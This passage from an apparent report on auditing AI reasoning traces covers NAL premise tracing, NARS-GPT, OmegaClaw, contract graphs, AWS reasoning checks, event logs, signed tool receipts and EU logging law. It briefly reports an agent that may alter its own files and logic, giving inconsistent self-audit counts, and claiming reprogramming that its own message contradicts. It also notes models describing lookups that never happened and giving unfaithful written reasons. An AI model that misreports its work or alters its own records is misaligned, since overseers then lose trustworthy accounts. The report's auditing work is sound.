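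Next, she traces the five given premises to their sources. P1 and P2 should lead to a drug reference, P3 and L2 to the pharmacy's policy, and L1 to the review list as it stood that day. She reads each passage to check that the premise matches it, and asks who or what chose each truth value. If the numbers for P2 are only a guess, the doctor's objection is reasonable.

The review list is worth checking because its compilers may have noted why they added each drug. If they added propranolol because beta-blockers are an asthma risk, both routes depend on P2 after all. The engine can't detect this because L1 entered the program as an input with its own number, and an evidential base goes back only as far as the inputs.

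Rechecking the rules is the easiest part. The four step records cover two deductions on the asthma route, one on the list route, and the revision that pooled them. The auditor looks up which version of the formulas the program used and repeats the arithmetic herself or with a small program of her own.

Then she looks for premises that the program missed. A statement that directly contradicts the answer has to contain both "propranolol" and "needs review", so she searches the memory for both terms together, then for either term. She needs the memory as it stood when the program answered, since the current copy may include later additions. This search would find the specialist's finding that propranolol doesn't need review, which would cut the frequency from 0.975 to 0.378. If nobody ever entered the finding, searching the memory won't reveal it, and she has to ask a pharmacologist what is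 missing.

Finally, she changes the disputed premise and replays the steps. The doctor believes that only about a fifth of beta-blockers are an asthma risk, so she lowers P2 from (0.9, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.9):

| Statement | Original P2 | Lowered P2 |
|---|---|---|
| P4, propranolol is an asthma risk | (0.9, 0.729) | (0.2, 0.162) |
| P5, propranolol needs review, by the asthma route | (0.9, 0.590) | (0.2, 0.029) |
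| P5 by the list route | (1.0, 0.81) | (1.0, 0.81) |
| P5 with both routes pooled | (0.975, 0.851) | (0.994, 0.811) |

The asthma route now provides almost no evidence for or against the answer, because a mostly false premise lends hardly any support to a deduction. The list route doesn't use P2 and still supports the answer at (1.0, 0.81).

The pooled frequency goes up, although the doctor was arguing against a review. The asthma route had supplied the only unfavourable evidence, and most of that evidence was removed with it. The confidence falls because the total drops from 5.71 pieces of evidence to 4.29. So the doctor may well be right about P2, but his prescription still needs a review. If the list entry also rests on P2, the auditor should set that route aside as well, which leaves (0.2, 0.029), practically no answer.

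This replay only recalculates the recorded steps. To find out whether the engine would have used different premises if P2 had been lower from the start, she has to restore its saved state and run it again.

Software can make several of these checks easier. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for exploring disputes in which rules have exceptions and arguments can defeat one another. For *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case about who owned a baseball, its engine builds 77 arguments from 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, and finds 24 attacks by one argument on another. A user can open any conclusion to see the counter-arguments and the replies to them. She can also preview which conclusions would change if she switched an assumption on or off.

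A language model answers questions about the case, and the server checks that every quotation in its answers appears word for word in the source documents. This catches invented quotations, but not accurate ones that don't support the point. The reasoning doesn't use the documents themselves, so a person still has to judge whether the facts in the program match the court's ruling. Bowers and colleagues demonstrate the tool but don't test whether people audit better with it.

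### NARS-GPT

*NARS-GPT* connects OpenAI's GPT-4 to a reasoner that uses Non-Axiomatic Logic. GPT-4 translates English sentences into logic, and the reasoner stores them and draws conclusions. According to its developers, the system can show which memory items support a conclusion and how certain that conclusion is. Their statement is the only evidence for this, because they provide scripts for comparing the system with GPT-4 alone but no scores.

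One user's experience suggests the limits of such pointers. In *NARS-GPT inferences*, Y A (2024) posted a session to the project's discussion group after using the program for about an hour. The user had typed in a short story about a fire, in which John says he put it out with gasoline and Carl says he went to the bathroom. When asked who was lying about what, the system answered that Carl was probably lying about extinguishing the fire, and cited memory item 9 and a confidence of 0.094. The user had expected it to flag John's claim about the gasoline, and asked the developers how it got the idea that Carl had extinguished the fire, since nobody had entered that information.

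A possible source is in the session log, where the user had also typed that John and Carl were both terrified. In NAL, a shared property is weak evidence that two people are alike, and therefore that one did what the other did. A confidence of 0.094 amounts to about a tenth of a piece of evidence, which would fit a guess like this.

GPT-4 then seems to have treated the low confidence as a sign of lying, when it only meant that the system had very little evidence. The program had also made an error at the start, when it stored "John says he extinguished the fire" as "John extinguished the fire", with a confidence of 0.9. The logic therefore no longer recorded that this was John's claim, which might be a lie.

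The system identified the memory item behind its answer, as its developers promise. But nobody had entered that item, so it was presumably a conclusion itself, and the answer didn't include the premises behind it. An auditor needs links that go all the way back to something a person or a document supplied.

### OmegaClaw

OmegaClaw is an open-source agent from the SingularityNET Foundation that runs continuously and sets its own goals. Its developers promise "auditable proof trails for its reasoning" in their description, *OmegaClaw Core*. Fetch.ai's guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* says that a language model directs two reasoning engines, one for NAL and one for Probabilistic Logic Networks.

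*AGI-26 Q&A Adversarial Prep Deck* (Botnick, 2026), a set of prepared answers to hostile conference questions, describes the main weakness of these trails. The starting truth values are the language model's educated guesses, which the deck says nobody has compared with real frequencies. The deck likens the system to a spreadsheet whose formulas anyone can audit but whose inputs somebody typed in by hand. It also acknowledges that visible reasoning isn't enough, because someone still has to audit it. Max Botnick is an OmegaClaw agent, so these concessions aren't official statements by the developers.

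The spreadsheet comparison is fair. If the engines calculate every conclusion by fixed formulas, as claimed in the deck, an outsider with the inputs can recalculate it, which isn't possible with a language model's own confidence score. But the word "proof" suggests that the conclusion is well supported, and exact arithmetic can't make up for guessed inputs, just as it couldn't make up for the default values in Brady's engine. The trails can be audited, but they are weak evidence for a conclusion until each starting value has a source.

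The developers warn in their disclaimer that the agent may modify or delete files and change its memory and operational logic while running. An agent that can do this shouldn't be the only keeper of its records.

An AI system shouldn't be its own only auditor. Ben Goertzel, who leads the research behind OmegaClaw, writes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* that the agent examined seven of its beliefs about itself and found nothing wrong, but a colleague's questions then exposed some of them as inflated. The agent gave the number of inflated beliefs as five in one message and two in a later one. Goertzel repeats both figures without resolving the difference, which only the original records could settle.

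According to the post's subtitle, the agent then "reprogrammed itself accordingly", but in the message Goertzel quotes, the agent reports that the new checks are not running in its continuous loop. The account comes from an enthusiastic developer and is weak evidence that OmegaClaw can audit itself.

### A contract that a model translates once

A language model is easier to audit if it does most of its work before any case arrives. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, use one to translate a contract into a graph of conditions, price brackets and formulas, which legal specialists then check against the text. For each transaction, a small model, GPT-5 mini, still picks the relevant clauses and passes the facts to ordinary code, which works out the result. The small model then words the answer.

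For every answer, the code records the input values, the condition or bracket that matched, each intermediate result and the order in which it went through the clauses. An auditor can re-run each step. The record also reveals choices that the contract leaves open. A sample clause sets one rate for shipments up to 0.5 tons and another for shipments between 0.5 and 0.75 tons. A shipment of exactly 0.5 tons fits both, but the code doesn't allow overlapping brackets, so whoever approves the graph has to choose which rate applies. The record shows which bracket the code used, but not whether the parties meant that one.

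The researchers tested the system on four real contracts with 100 invented transactions each. For comparison, GPT-5.2 (in two settings), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro read the whole contract for every transaction:

| Contract | Branches and brackets | Correct, contract graph | Correct, models reading the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | 1 | 100% | 91–100% |
| Municipal services | 3 | 100% | 36–96% |
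| Health cover | 5 | 100% | 69–91% |
| Logistics | 76 | 98% | 22–46% |
| All four | | 99.5% | 58–83% |

The models were good at arithmetic, but in 71% of their errors they applied it to the wrong thing, such as by charging one weight class at the rate for another. A record of which weight bracket the model matched would make that mistake easy to see.

Sójka and Kowalczyk describe their system's consistency as near-perfect, but their figures measure accuracy, and they don't report running the same transaction repeatedly. The system's code is consistent by design, because it always gives the same output for the same input. GPT-5 mini has no such guarantee, and it caused both of the system's errors by choosing the wrong clause in one case and leaving out some of the facts in the other.

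The system used 1.35 million tokens for the 400 transactions, about a tenth of the 13.44 million that GPT-5.2 used in its more accurate setting. The paper reports a cost saving of over 90% in one place and over 95% in another. The token count seems to exclude the original translation and the specialists' time, so the real saving depends on how many transactions share a contract.

Both researchers work for Delos, the company that makes the system, and we have only their word that it has run for over a year on more than 150 contracts. The accuracy test is better evidence, since the correct answers came from separately written code based on lawyers' readings. But the rival models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The researchers also concede that the comparison would have been stronger if they had given the models only the relevant clauses.

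If the translation is wrong, the code repeats the error in every transaction until someone corrects it. This is bad for the customers, but an auditor can find the fault by checking one graph instead of thousands of answers.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a service that checks chatbot answers against a company's rules. The company supplies a document such as a staff handbook, which AWS translates into formal rules. Several language models then translate each question and answer into logic, and a solver tests them against the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a full-time employee with 18 months' service who asks about parental leave. The chatbot replies that she is eligible. One rule grants leave to full-time staff with more than 12 months' service, so the checker finds the reply valid.

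Most findings list the premises (full-time, 18 months), the claims (eligible), a confidence score, and any relevant text that the models couldn't translate. The rest depends on the result:

| Result | What the finding adds |
|---|---|
| Valid | the rules that prove the claims, and a scenario in which they are true |
| Invalid | the rules that the claims break |
| Satisfiable | one scenario in which the claims are true and one in which they are false |
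| Impossible | the rules that conflict with the premises or with each other |
| Translation ambiguous | up to two competing translations, with scenarios that show how they differ |

"Satisfiable" is the least obvious. Suppose the employee had worked there for only 10 months and the chatbot told her she wasn't eligible. The rule grants leave after 12 months but doesn't deny it to anyone else, so some other rule might still make her eligible. The checker would return both possibilities, which shows the company that its policy has a gap.

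The confidence score is the share of the language models that produced equivalent translations, so 1.0 means that they all did. AWS's reference page for programmers, *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation*, likewise defines it as certainty about the translation. Unlike confidence in NAL, the score does not measure the amount of evidence, nor does it measure the chance that the chatbot is right. If every model turned "two years' service" into 2 in a field that counts months, the confidence would be 1.0 even though the translation was wrong.

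A valid result also covers only what the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who claims he may submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the checker may approve the claim. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, so an auditor should read the list of untranslated text before trusting the result.

Some features suit an audit well. A report links each rule to the statements in the source document that support it, and each published version of the policy is numbered and never changes. AWS advises customers to log the supporting rules as proof of validity. But the solver used those rules to check the reply, and they don't show how the chatbot produced it. The chatbot may have guessed without using the handbook.

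When AWS introduced the service, it promised that the checks could explain why a statement is accurate. This is the company's own claim. According to its documentation, however, only the solver's part is mathematically sound, and the translation may contain errors.

### Records designed for audit

Many systems treat logging as an afterthought. To prevent this, Chang and Chang (2026) propose in *TRACE* that an AI agent may not save a memory, approve a plan or make any other lasting change until a record with a verdict exists. Each record has fields for the claim, the premises, the evidence, the objections, any missing evidence, the verdict and the version of the policy used to reach it. Nobody may edit a stored record, so corrections are saved as new revisions. A program that acts on a record must add what it did, and must never treat an incomplete or unreadable record as approval.

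The field for missing evidence is especially useful because an ordinary trace has no place for a premise the program didn't have. In the pharmacy, a record might end with the verdict "defer" and list the patient's asthma history as missing. The dispensing program would then add to the record that it had held the prescription.

However, the storage service checks only that a record has the right form. Any process may write one, including a single call to a language model, so a well-formed record can contain invented premises. Chang and Chang offer a design but leave testing to future work, and nobody yet knows whether such records improve decisions.

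#### Event logs

Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, makes the log the authoritative version of everything an agent knows. His software, ActiveGraph, rebuilds the agent's working memory from a list of events that only grows. Each event records what produced it and any earlier event that triggered it. In Nakajima's example, an agent researches three companies as possible investments and produces 671 events, including those for 103 calls to a language model. A reader can trace a claim about one company's revenue back to the question, document, evidence and model call behind it.

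ActiveGraph also stores every reply from the language model with a hash of the exact request. During a replay, it uses the stored replies instead of calling the model again. In strict mode, it compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference. Anyone can check Nakajima's claim by installing the software and repeating the example. He doesn't claim that ActiveGraph makes agents more accurate.

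An auditor can also copy a log up to a chosen event, change something there and let the agent continue. If she changes step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from 150 onward have to run again. This is the agent's equivalent of lowering P2, but it is less precise. Once she alters the premises in a request, the stored reply no longer matches, and the model has to answer again. *Decision4Rec* (2026), which describes a recommendation system designed to run on ActiveGraph, notes that an open model returns the same probabilities for the same request but that a hosted one doesn't guarantee this. With a hosted model, the auditor therefore needs several runs with the change and several without it.

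The links in the log show which event triggered a model call and what the request contained, but not which parts of the request influenced the reply.

An auditor who finds a bad premise will want to know which other answers used it. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that can list everything downstream of an item. For a bad memory, it distinguishes the run that wrote it from the runs that read it. If L1 came from a misread scan, a recorder like this could identify every prescription that the mistake affected. NovaFabric's recorder also reports an error when it can't read a file of links, so nobody mistakes a damaged record for one with no links. These are its makers' descriptions, not test results.

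#### Receipts for tool calls

A language model's answer can describe a lookup that never happened. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) has the surrounding program run each tool and sign a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few key facts from them. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen. A checker compares the answer with the receipts and flags, for example, a claim of five emails when the receipt records three.

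Basu tested the method on 1,800 artificial answers, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. He reports that it caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound answers, with a delay of about 12 milliseconds. But his detection rates for the six kinds of error average 87%, which should equal the overall 91% because the test contains the same number of each kind. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones.

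According to the published formula, the signature covers the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the time and the two hashes, but not the number of results or the key facts. Basu nevertheless states that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature. An auditor should therefore recount the results from the original output, which its hash protects.

The method also uses the same secret key to sign and check receipts, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. Receipts protect the pharmacy against its own language model, but the pharmacy could write new receipts after a complaint, so an outside auditor still needs a hash kept by someone other than the pharmacy.

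Even a genuine receipt could show only that the program found propranolol on the review list at 2.05 p.m. As Basu acknowledges, it couldn't show that the list was right or that the reasoning from it was valid. It also couldn't show that the answer depended on the lookup.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act prescribes detailed contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. It doesn't require a list of premises and conclusions, so an inference trace would record more about each answer than the Act requires. A file containing only successful traces could still fall short, because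 it would leave out crashes and other faults that the logs are supposed to reveal.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. Credit scoring is on the Act's list, so the right would cover Alex, whom the lender refused because debt payments took 40% of his income. Railway refunds aren't on the list, so the right probably wouldn't cover Maya. The lender would have to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. A trace shows the main elements, which are Alex's debt share and the limit, but the lender would have to add whether a loan officer reviewed the result or could have overruled it.

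These duties are not yet fully in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the logging duty but depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so people may be unable to use it before December 2027 either.

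EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the phone-contract case. The court required a description of the procedure actually applied, and held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

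So a full trace alone wouldn't satisfy the ruling, but the lender could use it to write Alex a short letter: "We refused your application because your debt payments take 40% of your income, and our limit is just under 35%. With your income, payments below $1,750 would have met this condition." That would probably be enough if the trace is faithful and no other rule disqualified him. The full trace would still be useful to a regulator or court if the lender claimed a trade secret.

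A language model's written reasons are a riskier basis for such a letter. In the experiments with hints and suggestions, models often left out information that had changed their answers, so the written reasons may not describe how the model reached its decision. Before relying on them, the lender should at least change Alex's debt share, run the model again several times, and see whether the decision changes.
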